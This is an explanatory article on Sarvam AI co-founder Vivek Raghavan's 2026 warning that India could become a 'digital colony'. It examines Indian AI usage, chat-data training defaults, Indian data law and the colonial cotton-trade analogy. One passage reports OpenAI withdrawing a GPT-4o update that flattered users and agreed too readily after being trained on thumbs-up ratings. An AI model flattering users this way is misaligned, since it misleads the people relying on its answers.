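# Vivek Raghavan's warning that India could become a "digital colony" of foreign AI

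## What did Vivek Raghavan say, and what did he mean?

Vivek Raghavan is an Indian engineer and a co-founder of Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that trains AI models for Indian languages. Throughout 2026, he repeatedly warned audiences that India could become a "digital colony", his phrase for a country that depends on others for a core digital technology. American and Chinese companies make the most capable AI models, and Raghavan wants India to build its own.

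Raghavan gave this warning to students in October. Business Today's *India risks becoming a 'digital colony' without its own AI foundations* (26 October 2026) reported it along with his advice to experiment, reskill, and develop sovereign AI that serves India's diverse population. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and change without another country's permission. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (31 October 2026) repeated the phrase and linked it to India's reliance on foreign AI platforms and to user data.

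Raghavan also explained his reasons that year in a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February, in magazine interviews in March and June, and in a keynote at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November. His argument changed between February and November, though the phrase stayed much the same.

### The speaker and his company

Raghavan earned his first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. He became known for his work on Aadhaar, the national identity system, which gives each resident a number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. He was chief product manager and biometric architect at the authority that runs it, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026). He was later chief mentor to AI4Bharat, an open-source project for Indian-language AI, and advised Bhashini,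 the government's translation programme, according to SEMICON India's profile *Vivek Raghavan*. He and Pratyush Kumar, one of AI4Bharat's founders, started Sarvam in August 2023. By August 2026, Raghavan was on TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam AI co-founder Vivek Raghavan named among TIME's top AI leaders* (2026).

Sarvam sells companies, government bodies and developers speech and language models, applications that use them, such as voice agents, and computing capacity in India. If more Indian ministries and banks see foreign AI as a danger, more of them are likely to buy from Sarvam, and its case for public subsidy becomes stronger.

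Raghavan is one of the few people who know first-hand what it takes to train a large model in India. He told the February summit that Sarvam could not have trained its language models without a grant of computing time from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, approved in March 2024, that subsidises computing power and Indian models. His speeches have also tended to coincide with company news. Sarvam launched its own large models at the same summit, and the June interview followed a funding round of $234 million. In November, on the day Business Standard reported his keynote, the company opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models on machines in India. His praise of Sarvam's models therefore needs outside confirmation, but his concessions to foreign rivals are easier to take at face value.

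Raghavan's work on Aadhaar explains much of how he argues. He said in February that many of the technologies in the field were proprietary before Aadhaar, and that his team built an open-source public system in their place, which led to the India Stack, a set of shared digital services for identity, payments and documents. He drew a general rule from this, that over long periods "sovereignty will always trump technical leads that are short term", according to the transcript of Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The rule may not apply to AI. Aadhaar had no foreign competitor in identifying Indian residents, and the state could make people use it. An Indian language model has to win users who can open ChatGPT on the same phone, and its makers have to keep replacing it as rivals improve.

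### A farmer's question

A phone call can show where a country might depend on foreigners. Suppose a farmer in Maharashtra calls an advice line and asks, in Marathi, whether to harvest her onions before the rain. Sarvam already does similar work. Its voice agents have collected information from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry, according to *Sarvam raises $234 million in first close of $300 million Series B*, an announcement by HCLTech, the Indian technology company that led the investment.

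The phone network carries the farmer's voice to a data centre, where a speech model turns it into text. A language model reads the text as tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and writes its answer one token at a time. A third model turns the answer into spoken Marathi, which the farmer hears a moment later. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. It runs on GPUs, the chips also used to train most AI models, and the provider usually bills the advice line for each token the language model reads or writes.

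The language model in the middle of the call is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted, by its makers or others, to many tasks, including farm advice. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Sarvam's largest model at the time of the February summit had 105 billion parameters. Some companies keep their parameters private, so to use their models the advice line has to send every question to servers they control. Other companies publish the parameters, and the advice line can download these open-weight models and run them on its own machines, in Pune or elsewhere.

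The AI stack is all the layers that the call needs, from chips and data centres through models to the advice line itself. In the March interview with Business Today, Raghavan listed the layers from the bottom up: energy, chips, the skill of running those chips efficiently at scale, models, and the platforms and specialised applications that use them. "Sovereignty has to be built across all these layers," he said. On chips, he said India is "not in that race today" and will have to import them, though that could change in perhaps five years.

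By that standard nobody in India yet has sovereign AI, including Sarvam. Others set a lower bar. Jaspreet Bindra, who founded the firm AI & Beyond, told the same magazine that the achievement is having a capability "of whatever scale" that Indians built in-house. So one person calling for sovereign AI may mean an Indian model on American chips, while another means an entire Indian industry, including the power stations. Raghavan has used "sovereign" in both senses. In February he presented Sarvam's platform as sovereign because the company had trained its models from scratch, without depending on anyone else's model or data.

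### How the argument moved

Raghavan expressed the idea before he used the phrase "digital colony." In April 2025, *Making GenAI For India Scale* (Chintapali, 2025) quoted him as saying that India must understand AI "from the ground up" and not just rely on foreign systems. That August, he wrote in a column for Business Today (2025) that strategic autonomy requires a country to develop local talent.

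In his February keynote, Raghavan presented this as a threat. He said India must understand AI "from the foundational level", or "we will become a digital colony" that depends on other countries. The news agencies PTI, on NewsDrum (2026), and ANI, in The Tribune's *India must develop sovereign AI to avoid 'digital colony' risk* (2026), both reported his words almost exactly as they appear in the transcript. The danger he described here was that India would fail to understand the technology. He hardly mentioned data or trade, and he dismissed the contest over the largest model and the fastest chip as a matter of "transitory technical advantages". Most of the speech was hopeful. He argued that India's many languages, large market and habit of keeping costs low were advantages, and that a small team had shown that Indians could do the work.

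In March he spoke to Business Today of "technological colonisation", meaning that India would only consume in a future that others had shaped. By June he was emphasising supply. The US government had just restricted access to advanced AI, and Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) said this lent weight to his warning. The next day, Agarwal's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026) quoted him as saying "we can't rely on anybody else". He pointed to American directives on technology exports, asked for computing infrastructure in India, and urged policymakers and investors to back a handful of "national champions" with long-term capital, a group for which Sarvam would be an obvious candidate.

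He also told Agarwal that the United States and China were "way ahead in this game" and that catching up would probably take more investment than India was making. This is hard to reconcile with the February speech. If technical leads are transitory, a country could wait for them to fade and build cheaply later. Raghavan may think that leads fade only for countries that keep developing AI, since the others never acquire the people who could catch up. That would make the two statements consistent, but he has not said this.

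Raghavan made the comparison with colonial trade in his Bengaluru keynote in November. He said people are proud that India is the largest user of ChatGPT, and that they should not be. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) quoted him as saying that a hundred years ago India exported cotton and imported cloth, "and that was a colony". Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026) reported the same parallel a day later. The danger was now an unequal exchange, in which India supplies the raw material and buys back the product. He had also softened the forecast, from saying in February that India "will" become a digital colony unless it builds to saying in November that there was "a danger we may".

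The October talk falls between these versions. Its headline stresses India's "own AI foundations", which is closest to Raghavan's February remarks about foundations and understanding. That emphasis would suit an audience of students, who can do little about export rules or terms of trade but can learn how the technology works.

### Five claims inside one phrase

Taken together, the speeches and interviews contain five separate claims. Each needs its own evidence.

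1. **Access can be withdrawn.** A foreign company, or the government above it, could stop serving Indian users, and the farmer's advice line would go dead. This is the argument of June. It turns on what the law allows, on what governments have already done, and on how quickly an Indian customer could switch to something else.

2. **Indian data improves foreign models.** In November Raghavan described a loop: a user's question leaves the country, the provider trains on it, the model becomes more responsive, and more people use it. In June he had added that dependence on foreign platforms could limit India's ability to improve its own models. The loop works only where providers do train on what Indians type and say, and where this material makes a real difference to the result.

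3. **India pays for the finished product.** Raghavan left this one mostly to the cloth in his comparison and to the complaint, in Business Standard's paraphrase, that India is "renting the stack". He gave no figure for what the country spends on foreign AI or for what it gets in return. A payment abroad is not a loss in itself, since the buyer may earn more from the service than it costs.

4. **Foreign models fit Indian users badly.** India has 22 official languages, and the way people speak changes every 50 kilometres, he said in February. He told BestMediaInfo that global models may contain only a minuscule share of Indian-language data, whereas 10 to 20 per cent of Sarvam's training tokens are Indian in origin. In Bengaluru he granted that foreign models "have become better in Indian languages", an admission against his own interest. He added that almost 57 per cent of people prefer to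 use AI in their own language. That figure measures demand; it does not tell anyone how well a given model speaks Marathi. Cost is part of the fit as well, because a service that few farmers can afford is of little use to them.

5. **A country that does not build the technology cannot understand it.** This is the oldest of his arguments and the hardest to test. Kumar, his co-founder, offered a yardstick of sorts in The Sarvam Moment: the company tracks how much of the knowledge needed to build a competitive language model it can develop in-house. But engineers can learn a great deal by studying and adapting open-weight models, and how much more they learn by training one from nothing is an open question.

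Some of these claims can be true when others are not. If the advice line downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it in Pune, nobody abroad can switch that copy off, and the farmer's words need not leave India. But the model may handle her Marathi poorly, and the staff who run it may not know how to train a better one. If the line instead rents an American model with excellent Marathi, the farmer gets a good answer, but the line has no protection if the provider cuts it off. Raghavan would call India a digital colony in either case, though fixing the first problem takes language data and training experience, while fixing the second takes a backup supplier.

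## How much do Indians use foreign AI, and what happens to their data?

India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, and their number had doubled since January, Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, told The Economic Times in early November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). He gave no total, but in February OpenAI (2026) put the number at more than 100 million, the last count available. If January's number was close to that, India would now have around 200 million weekly users, though OpenAI has not published that figure.

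Two weeks after that interview, Raghavan called India the largest user of ChatGPT, and by OpenAI's own ranking he was right. Yet for much of the year India was known as OpenAI's second-largest market. *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (Constantin, 2026) still used the phrase in late June, and *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future* (Singh, 2026) reported that month that both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described India that way. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ranked India behind the United States in February, he was counting weekly users on free and paid plans together, not revenue, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026). So the two descriptions probably both count weekly users, but at different times, and India overtook the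 United States between February and November.

India accounted for roughly 20 per cent of the world's downloads of generative AI apps but only about 1 per cent of the money spent in them, according to estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower in TechCrunch's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* (2026). The spending figure leaves out company contracts and subscriptions bought on the web, so it understates what Indians pay.

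Sensor Tower estimated that in January 2026 ChatGPT had 180 million monthly users in India, Google's Gemini 118 million, the AI search service Perplexity 19 million and Meta AI 12 million. Monthly figures run higher than weekly ones because they include people who open the app once and don't return. The estimates also don't fully match OpenAI's own numbers. Vengattil, in *Sensor Tower*, a report for Reuters, gave ChatGPT 73 million daily users in India soon after the free plans began, more than double the American figure, yet Altman later placed India second by weekly users. Perhaps Sensor Tower measures use on phones better than use on office computers.

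Anthropic found that India produced 5.8 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer service in one week of November 2025, again second to the United States. But adjusted for working-age population, India ranked 101st of 116 countries. Much of the Indian use appears to come from the IT industry, since 45.2 per cent of the tasks involved software, the highest share of any country, and four states (Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi) accounted for more than half of the Indian total.

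ChatGPT's Indian audience is broader, and it is young. People aged 18 to 24 send just under half of the messages, and people under 35 send about 80 per cent, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026). Sensor Tower found that Americans spent about 21 per cent more time each week on chatbot apps than Indians did in 2025.

### Free subscriptions and company contracts

Foreign companies gave away paid plans to get these users. Perplexity bundled its Pro plan with the mobile operator Airtel in 2025. Google then announced 18 free months of its AI Pro plan, which includes Gemini, through Airtel's larger rival Jio. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk also reported 18 months, for all of Jio's 505 million customers, while The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads* reported one year. OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan at 399 rupees a month, free for a year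 from November 2025.

The Go offer immediately cut OpenAI's in-app revenue in India, which fell by 33 per cent in November 2025 and another 32 per cent in December, to less than half of October's level. By late February 2026 Perplexity had ended the Airtel bundle and OpenAI had closed the Go offer to new users. The first people to take free Go reached the end of their year in November 2026, the same month Prabhjeet Singh said his main challenge was turning users into subscribers. The free period for early Jio customers lasts until about spring 2027. Many of the Indians now counted as users have therefore never had to decide whether the paid product is worth its price, though those who decline can keep using the free version.

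The companies are betting that a minority of users will pay. An analyst at the research firm TechArc said in Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* that it would be a massive opportunity if even 10 or 20 per cent of India's digital users eventually subscribed. India has just over a billion internet users, so this would mean 100 to 200 million subscribers. OpenAI has also turned to advertising. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI promised to keep chats, chat history and personal details from advertisers, and to keep ads away from subjects such as health and politics.

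Businesses often get foreign AI through India's IT services companies. In June 2026 Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of them, announced a partnership with Anthropic under which it would train 50,000 employees on Claude, build industry-specific products on it and sell them jointly with Anthropic, Business Today reported. The US government's order restricting Anthropic's newest models came a day later. Infosys and HCLTech have also signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Tata group is also a large customer of OpenAI. In February it planned to give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands of employees at Tata Consultancy Services.

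When an IT services firm builds a claims system for an insurer on top of Claude, the insurer's customers depend on Anthropic without having heard of it. It is hard to tell how common this is. Prabhjeet Singh said Indian businesses were moving from pilots into production but gave no customer count, and in June an analyst told Business Today that most IT companies were still making that move.

### One question, two accounts

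Raghavan claimed that a query leaves the country and then trains a foreign model. If the farmer in Maharashtra skips the advice line and types her question about onions into a free ChatGPT account on her phone, the app sends her words to OpenAI's servers, in the United States or wherever else the company runs the model. OpenAI offers Indian storage and processing only to certain business, education and developer customers, so she has no way to keep her question in India.

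After the model answers, the conversation stays in her account, but her message does not change the model right away. Companies gather conversations over months, filter them, try to remove names and other identifying details, and train a later version on part of what remains. Whether they can use her question depends on a setting that most users may never open. Under the terms their makers published in 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handled this setting as follows.

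| | ChatGPT (Free, Go, Plus, Pro) | Gemini app | Claude (Free, Pro, Max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | On, unless the user switches it off | On, unless the user switches it off | User is asked, with the switch already set to on |
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
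| How to opt out | Data Controls: turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off "Keep Activity"; Google then holds chats for up to 72 hours | Privacy settings: turn off "Help improve Claude" |

Opting out affects only future training, because a company cannot easily remove a conversation from a model it has already trained. Someone who opts out on ChatGPT can still give OpenAI a whole conversation for training by later pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, because the company treats feedback separately. None of the three has said how many Indians change the default. ChatGPT Go counts as a consumer plan, so people who subscribed through the free year had the same default as users with free accounts.

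Foreign courts can also affect whether Indians' data is deleted. In 2025 an American judge in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. The order lasted several months and covered consumer accounts, including those of users in India, who had no say in the case.

Now suppose she rings the advice line, which sends her question to OpenAI through its API, the connection that lets one company's software use another's model. The advice line is a business customer, and OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they agree. Anthropic and Google make the same commitment for their main business services. OpenAI normally keeps API requests and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Customers it approves can get zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store the content after the model answers.

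Since 2025 OpenAI has let eligible business customers store their content in India, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Asia*. That offer covered stored files and conversations (data "at rest") but, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*, not data the model was processing. A company could therefore store its data in India while its questions were still processed abroad. In January 2026 OpenAI added regional processing for its enterprise, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT, but only in the United States or Europe, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

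On 12 November 2026, five days before Raghavan's Bengaluru keynote, OpenAI began processing some API requests on servers in India, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to process API data, run AI inference locally for Indian companies* (2026). Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026) says this removes a significant barrier, especially in financial services.

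According to Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI's India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026), the option covers only one model, GPT-6 Luna, and the customer needs zero data retention, a project registered to the India region and the Indian web address for requests. The option accepts text and, with extra approval, images, but not audio, so the advice line would first have to transcribe the farmer's speech elsewhere. OpenAI's hosted tools are unavailable, and the guarantee does not cover system data or other companies' services.

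If the advice line meets all these conditions, the farmer's question stays in India during processing, and OpenAI neither keeps a copy of the content afterwards nor trains later models on it. Raghavan's description would then be wrong about both where the question goes and how it is used. He is right about both for a free account with default settings, where OpenAI may train on the question, but in November he was wrong to speak of AI systems in general.

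In practice, people also use their personal accounts for work. About 35 per cent of consumer ChatGPT messages in India concern work, compared with around 30 per cent worldwide, and OpenAI's count excludes enterprise plans. If a clerk pastes a client's letter into free ChatGPT, consumer terms apply whatever contract the employer has signed, so a business account protects the employer's data only when staff use it.

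An American company still controls its service when the servers are in India. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or order can require a provider to hand over stored data it controls, even if the data is held abroad. Zero data retention protects against this better than Indian servers do, because it leaves the provider with little to hand over.

### What Indian law requires

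India has a data protection law that could change the defaults, but most of it does not yet apply. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the government published the detailed rules in November 2025. The Act covers digital personal data processed in India, and processing abroad by companies that offer goods or services to people in India, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do.

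A company that wants to use someone's personal data will need consent or one of a short list of other grounds. Consent has to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given by "a clear affirmative action". Before asking, the company must explain in plain language which data it wants and why, and people must be able to read the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A parent has to consent for anyone under 18, and the Act bars tracking children or targeting advertisements at them, subject to exemptions.

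These terms are hard to reconcile with a training setting that is on by default. The farmer typed her question to get an answer, and OpenAI can answer her without training on what she wrote. A regulator could reasonably conclude that training is a second purpose and needs its own consent. But the Act also lets companies use data that a person has volunteered for a specified purpose, as long as she has not objected, and they could list training as one of the purposes in the notice. No Indian authority has decided whether training needs separate consent. The answer would affect Sarvam as much as its foreign rivals, because the same rules apply to Indian companies.

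The 2023 Act lets personal data go to any country unless the government restricts that country by notification. Earlier drafts would have forced companies to keep copies of some data in India. The 2025 rules also let the government set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state or its agencies, and name kinds of data that "significant data fiduciaries", which it designates based on the volume or sensitivity of the data they handle, must not send out of India. The farmer's question can therefore lawfully leave India unless the government uses one of these powers.

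Stricter rules for particular industries remain in force alongside the Act. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. They may process it abroad, but must delete the foreign copy and return the data to India within about a day. This helps explain why financial companies in particular wanted their data processed in India.

The November 2025 timetable brings the law into force in three steps:

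- **November 2025:** the definitions and the provisions that set up the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose fines.
- **November 2026:** registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent in one place.
- **May 2027:** nearly everything else, including notice, consent, security, deletion, children's data, individual rights and transfers abroad.

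On this timetable, the farmer cannot use the new law in December 2026 to challenge the training default. Until May 2027 she has to rely on rules made in 2011 under the Information Technology Act. They require consent for a short list of sensitive data, such as passwords, health records and financial details, and let a company send such data abroad only if it will have the same level of protection there. After May 2027, the most serious failure, inadequate security, can cost a company up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees.

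### How much a chat is worth to a model

Raghavan's loop also requires Indian chats to make the model noticeably better, and this last part may be weak even where a company trains on them. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, books and code. Its makers then train it further on a much smaller set of examples and ratings that show what a good answer looks like. User conversations matter mainly at this second stage.

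The clearest public measurement is an old one, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). Researchers took GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned from about 300 billion tokens, and trained versions of it on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from people using OpenAI's API. Hired workers wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. People who compared the results preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion, so a small amount of the right data had made up for a hundredfold difference in size. But the prompts only showed what people wanted to ask, and the model learned how to respond from the paid workers' answers and rankings.

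Indian chats would add up to a lot of text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. If 100 million Indians write at that rate, and we assume an average of 50 tokens per message, which may be too high, they type nearly seven trillion tokens a year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. But a model learns very little physics from millions of people asking for help with the same problem. It would learn more from a textbook chapter, which is probably already in its training data.

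A company can learn more from users' reactions than from their questions, because reactions show which answers worked. But training on those reactions can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after a few days because the updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which requires no user chats.

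Raghavan's argument for the loop is stronger for Indian languages. Public text in Marathi is scarce compared with English, and Marathi on the web may look little like a farmer's question, which can include local crop names and mix Marathi, Hindi and English. From real conversations, a company would learn which words people use and where its model misinterprets them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published how much their models gain from Indian chats, so outsiders do not know how large this benefit is.

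Sarvam never sees the questions that people ask ChatGPT. This is the main practical problem behind Raghavan's complaint in June that dependence on foreign AI makes it harder for India to improve its own models. An Indian institution could collect some of this data itself. In *WildChat*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to record and publish their conversations, and gathered a million of them in dozens of languages.

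## Is the comparison with colonial trade sound?

Raghavan's cotton-and-cloth analogy works only if the exchange of cotton for cloth itself harmed India, and if the exchange of data for AI shares the feature that caused the harm.

### Why Indian weavers lost their markets

India was a major exporter of textiles in the early eighteenth century. *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008) reports that by the middle of the nineteenth century India had lost all of its textile export market and much of its home market, mainly to Britain. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to about 2 per cent in 1900, though much of that fall reflects growth elsewhere.

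*Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700-1850* (Broadberry and Gupta, 2009) traces the reversal to wages. British workers earned more than four times as much as Indian workers in the early eighteenth century. British manufacturers could not afford to copy India's labour-intensive methods, so they had a strong reason to look for machines.

An earlier version of the paper, Broadberry and Gupta's *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*, compares the labour cost of British and Indian cloth by dividing wages by output per worker. In 1770 a Lancashire worker earned six times as much as an Indian worker and produced about two and a half times as much, so the labour in British cloth cost 2.4 times as much. By 1820 the Lancashire worker earned about five times as much and produced sixteen times as much, so the labour in British cloth cost a third as much as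 in Indian cloth. The 1820 estimate is less reliable because it relies on British productivity inferred from falling export prices and on the assumption that Indian productivity stood still. But machines had clearly reduced the labour needed for spinning. Turning 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn took 2,000 hours of work in England in 1780 and 135 in 1825.

Transport costs protected Indian weavers from British competition for longer in their home market. British cloth's share of the Indian market rose from 3.9 per cent in the early 1830s to 35.3 per cent in the late 1850s and 58.4 per cent in 1880–81.

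Clingingsmith and Williamson give more weight to India's own troubles, which they find mattered as early as 1700. As the Mughal empire broke up and droughts became more frequent, grain prices rose. Weavers then needed higher money wages to feed themselves, which made their cloth more expensive before British machines had much effect.

Historians disagree about how much British policy contributed to the decline of India's textile industry. Parliament banned printed Indian calicoes in 1701 and extended the ban to white ones in 1721, except for re-export. Broadberry and Gupta think the bans made little difference, because traders got around them. In *Dadabhai Naoroji* (2022), Patel emphasises a later period, when Manchester manufacturers pressed for heavy tariffs on Indian textiles that British textiles did not face in return.

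None of these accounts attributes India's loss of its weaving to raw cotton exports. Lancashire spun mostly American cotton, and it would probably have undersold Indian weavers even if India had exported no cotton. India lacked the machines and the people who could build and run them. So the history supports Raghavan's claim that a country needs to master the technology itself, but gives much less support to his complaint about exporting data.

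His date is also inaccurate. A hundred years ago, in 1926, Indian mills and handlooms were again making most of the country's cloth. The mills had started with imported machinery, some of it ordered through the London firm of Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian cotton trader and politician.

### Naoroji and the drain of wealth

Naoroji, who moved to England in 1855 and won a seat in the House of Commons in 1892 (Gresham College, 2023), is better known for the theory that Britain was draining India's wealth. This complaint is separate from the loss of weaving, although people who speak of digital colonies often treat them as the same.

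According to the drain theory, the colonial government taxed Indians and spent part of the money in Britain or on British interests. It paid British officials, serviced high-interest railway loans, and charged India for wars such as the 1868 expedition to Abyssinia. To cover these payments, India had to export more than it imported every year and received nothing for the difference. Naoroji called this "an increase of exports without adequate compensation" in *The Benefits of British Rule*, his 1871 account of what India had gained and lost.

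In 1867 he put the outflow at £33 million a year, about a quarter of Indian tax revenue, according to Patel's *Naoroji’s ‘Drain of Wealth’ Approach*. In 1871 his estimate was lower, at more than £12 million. A paper on the Reserve Bank of India's website puts India's national income in 1861 at 731 crore rupees, or about £730 million. His two estimates come to roughly 4.5 and 1.6 per cent of that figure.

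Critics say India got something in return for most of this money. History Reclaimed, a group of historians who contest hostile accounts of Britain's past, argues that loans raised in London cost India less than those raised in India, and that the government's own transfers rarely exceeded 1 per cent of national income. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2025) rejected Oxfam's claim that Britain extracted $65 trillion from India between 1765 and 1900, though he agreed that the colonial government spent too little on welfare and too much on its army.

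Nogues-Marco, however, concluded in *Measuring Colonial Extraction* that the available figures do support a drain of wealth from India under the East India Company, which ruled until 1858. Monthly Review argues more broadly that Britain treated India's export earnings as its own and used them to finance investment abroad. Part of the dispute is about consent, because the Indians who paid for the army and the loans had no vote on either, even if both were worth the price.

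Naoroji also described a "moral drain", which is much closer to what worries Raghavan. Britons held the senior posts in government, ran the most powerful companies and filled the technical jobs, so Indians could not gain experience in such work. In 1906 Naoroji told the Indian National Congress that India was losing "wealth, work, and wisdom".

His remedies, according to Patel, included campaigning for free universal education, urging the industrialist Jamsetji Tata to raise money from Indian princes instead of foreigners, and selecting European technicians to work in Indian-owned mills, where they could pass on their skills. He supported *swadeshi*, or economic self-reliance, without endorsing a boycott of foreign goods. He also had a commercial interest, because his firm sold British machinery to the kind of mills he promoted.

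### Who spoke of data colonies before Raghavan

The modern vocabulary dates mostly from 2019, when the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued in *The Costs of Connection* that companies now appropriate human life by turning it into data, as colonial powers once appropriated land and labour. They accept that the violence of historical colonialism is missing, and base the comparison on the appropriation. In their account, both American and Chinese companies take part, and Americans are colonised as well as Indians. An Indian company that harvested Indians' data would also fit the description.

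Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism*, an article whose main case is South Africa, is closer to Raghavan's view. Kwet argued that American companies control the software, hardware and networks that poorer countries depend on, and use that control to collect rent and data and to shape politics and culture. But he wanted free software and decentralised systems controlled by their users, whereas Raghavan wants investors and the state to back a few national champions.

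At an investment summit in Gujarat in January 2019, Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, brought the idea into Indian business. He recalled Gandhi's movement against political colonisation and called for a new one against "data colonisation". He said Indians should own and control their data, and that companies, especially global ones, should not. Reliance owned the mobile operator Jio and was preparing to compete with Amazon and Walmart in online retail, so limits on foreign companies' use of Indian data would have helped it. The next year Ambani sold stakes in Jio's parent company to Facebook for $5.7 billion and to Google for $4.5 billion, and Jio has since given its customers free access to Gemini. He may have objected mainly to foreign technology companies that had no Indian partner.

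Bhavish Aggarwal, who founded the taxi-hailing company Ola and the AI company Krutrim, made the cotton comparison in July 2024, before Raghavan's keynote. "Now we're exporting data and bringing intelligence from abroad," he told the news agency ANI, as ThePrint reported, and he called the result "techno-colonialism". He said India stored only a tenth of its data at home and paid dollars to buy back the AI made from the rest.

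The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) compared the technology companies to the East India Company, describing both as instruments of state power. It quoted A.S. Rajgopal, of the Indian cloud provider NxtGen, as saying that the US government wants intelligence about what people are doing. Like Ambani, Aggarwal and Raghavan, Rajgopal works for a company that sells an Indian alternative.

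Usha Ramanathan, a lawyer and privacy campaigner with nothing similar to sell, makes much the same criticism of India itself. In *AI for Development*, an interview published in 2026, she says the promoters of Aadhaar, which Raghavan helped to design, saw poor people's data as a resource that businesses could profit from. Keeping data in India would not address her objection that the state and companies gained while people whose identity checks failed lost access to food.

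### How far data resembles cotton

Data, unlike cotton, is not used up when a company uses it. During the American Civil War, British demand drove up the price of Indian cotton, and village weavers could no longer afford it, according to Patel. But after the farmer in Maharashtra asks ChatGPT about her onions, she can ask Sarvam the same question, and OpenAI's copy of the data does not reduce what Sarvam or anyone else can collect.

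Raghavan's defenders can reply that the copy is still on OpenAI's servers, where no Indian company can learn from it. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti made this point more generally in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Many companies can use the same data at once, so society gains when they share it, but a company that owns data may hoard it to keep competitors out. If hoarding is the problem, India would do better to make companies share data, or to collect its own, than to stop data from leaving.

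The farmer also gets something in return for her question, usually without paying. This strongly supports the critics, since on these terms Indians receive a costly service and give up very little. But Raghavan told Business Today (2026) in February that offering for free a product that cost billions to make would count as "dumping" in any other industry. He called for a policy response and asked the government to become an early customer of Indian AI.

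The legal term "dumping" fits poorly. World Trade Organization rules on dumping cover goods, not services, and they compare the export price with the price at home, where ChatGPT also has a free version. The free year of ChatGPT Go comes closer, because OpenAI did not offer it to Americans. The economic worry is more serious. Cheap British cloth benefited the Indians who bought it but ruined many Indian weavers, and free chatbots could likewise help millions of users while leaving Indian developers without paying customers. If those developers gave up, the foreign companies could raise their prices, but not far while anyone can download an open-weight model and offer a cheaper service.

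Some Indians supply labour as well as data. RUPE's *Imperialism and the Digitalisation of India*, a left-wing analysis, points to the workers around the world who label images to train AI systems. These workers resemble the cotton growers more closely than ChatGPT's users do, because they sell a raw input at a low price and someone else earns the profit on the finished product.

The analogy is weakest on government. Colonial India could not set its own trade policy. From 1896 its British rulers charged Indian mills a 3.5 per cent excise on their cloth, to match the duty on imports from Lancashire, and did not abolish it until 1926. India's parliament can now tax or restrict foreign AI or subsidise competitors, and voters can replace it. Kwet would say that control of the software and networks gives a foreign country power over India without ruling it. That power is real, but a government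 that can legislate against it is in a much better position than Naoroji was.

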